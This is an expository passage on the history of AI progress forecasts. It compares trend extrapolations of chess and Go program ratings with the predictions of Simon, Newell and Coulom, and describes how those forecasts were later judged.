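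Bernstein's chess program of 1957 may have played at a rating of about 800, and Mac Hack, ten years later, at about 1300, a gain of 50 points a year. At that rate, programs would reach the world champion's level, which Hsu put at about 2900 on the American scale, in 1999. Chess 4.7 was rated about 2000 in 1978, and the faster rate of gain from Mac Hack to Chess 4.7 gives a date of 1992. Either forecast would have been much closer to the actual date than ten years from 1957.

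But the first of these forecasts depends heavily on a guess about the rating of Bernstein's program. If the program had really rated 1000, the gain would be 30 points a year and the forecast date about 2020. A reliable trend requires years of good measurements, which nobody had when Simon spoke.

Progress in computer chess turned out to be unusually regular. Moravec's chart shows ratings rising fairly steadily from 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* examined the best program on a Swedish rating list at the end of each year and found no jump equal to ten or more years of ordinary progress.

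Go had a cruder measure, the number of extra stones a program needed. Grace had estimated in 2013 that programs gained about one stone a year. At that rate, programs would have needed until 2018 to make up the four stones that Crazy Stone received in March 2014. That is two to three years after AlphaGo's first win, whereas Coulom's guess was more than eight years too late. The experts were reacting to a recent slowdown. In *Go-bot, Go* (July 2014), Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto noted that progress had been slower for a few years and predicted only that programs would "eventually" match grandmasters.

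Neither method would have helped much with theorem proving, because researchers had no scale for placing a program between the Logic Theorist and a mathematician, and no steady series of results to extrapolate.

### How people later judged the forecasts

Conversable Economist concludes that the problems in the 1957 speech were harder than Simon and Newell had thought. The post suggests that the people with the most imagination and expertise may be so excited by advances in their field that they understate the difficulties. It adds that overoptimism in 1957 does not prove that later optimism is unfounded. Excitement fits the forecasts of Simon, Bellman and McCarthy, but not that of Coulom, who was as expert as anyone and was too pessimistic.

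Simon still defended the predictions in 1998, when the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport asked him for the source of the one about chess. In his reply (Rapaport and Simon 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*), Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology". He said he would make them again for the same reasons, and added, "Some people never seem to learn." His view is defensible if only the direction of the predictions matters, since a computer had beaten the world chess champion the year before. But he and Newell had given each prediction a deadline, and all four deadlines had passed thirty years earlier.

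The same record made other people cautious, sometimes too cautious. Robinson (1995) estimated that a proposed faster chess machine would be rated near 3000, enough to challenge anyone, assuming that each doubling of speed added about 40 points at that level. Robinson then warned against the overconfidence that had led top computer scientists to lose bets to David Levy. Deep Blue beat Kasparov two years later.
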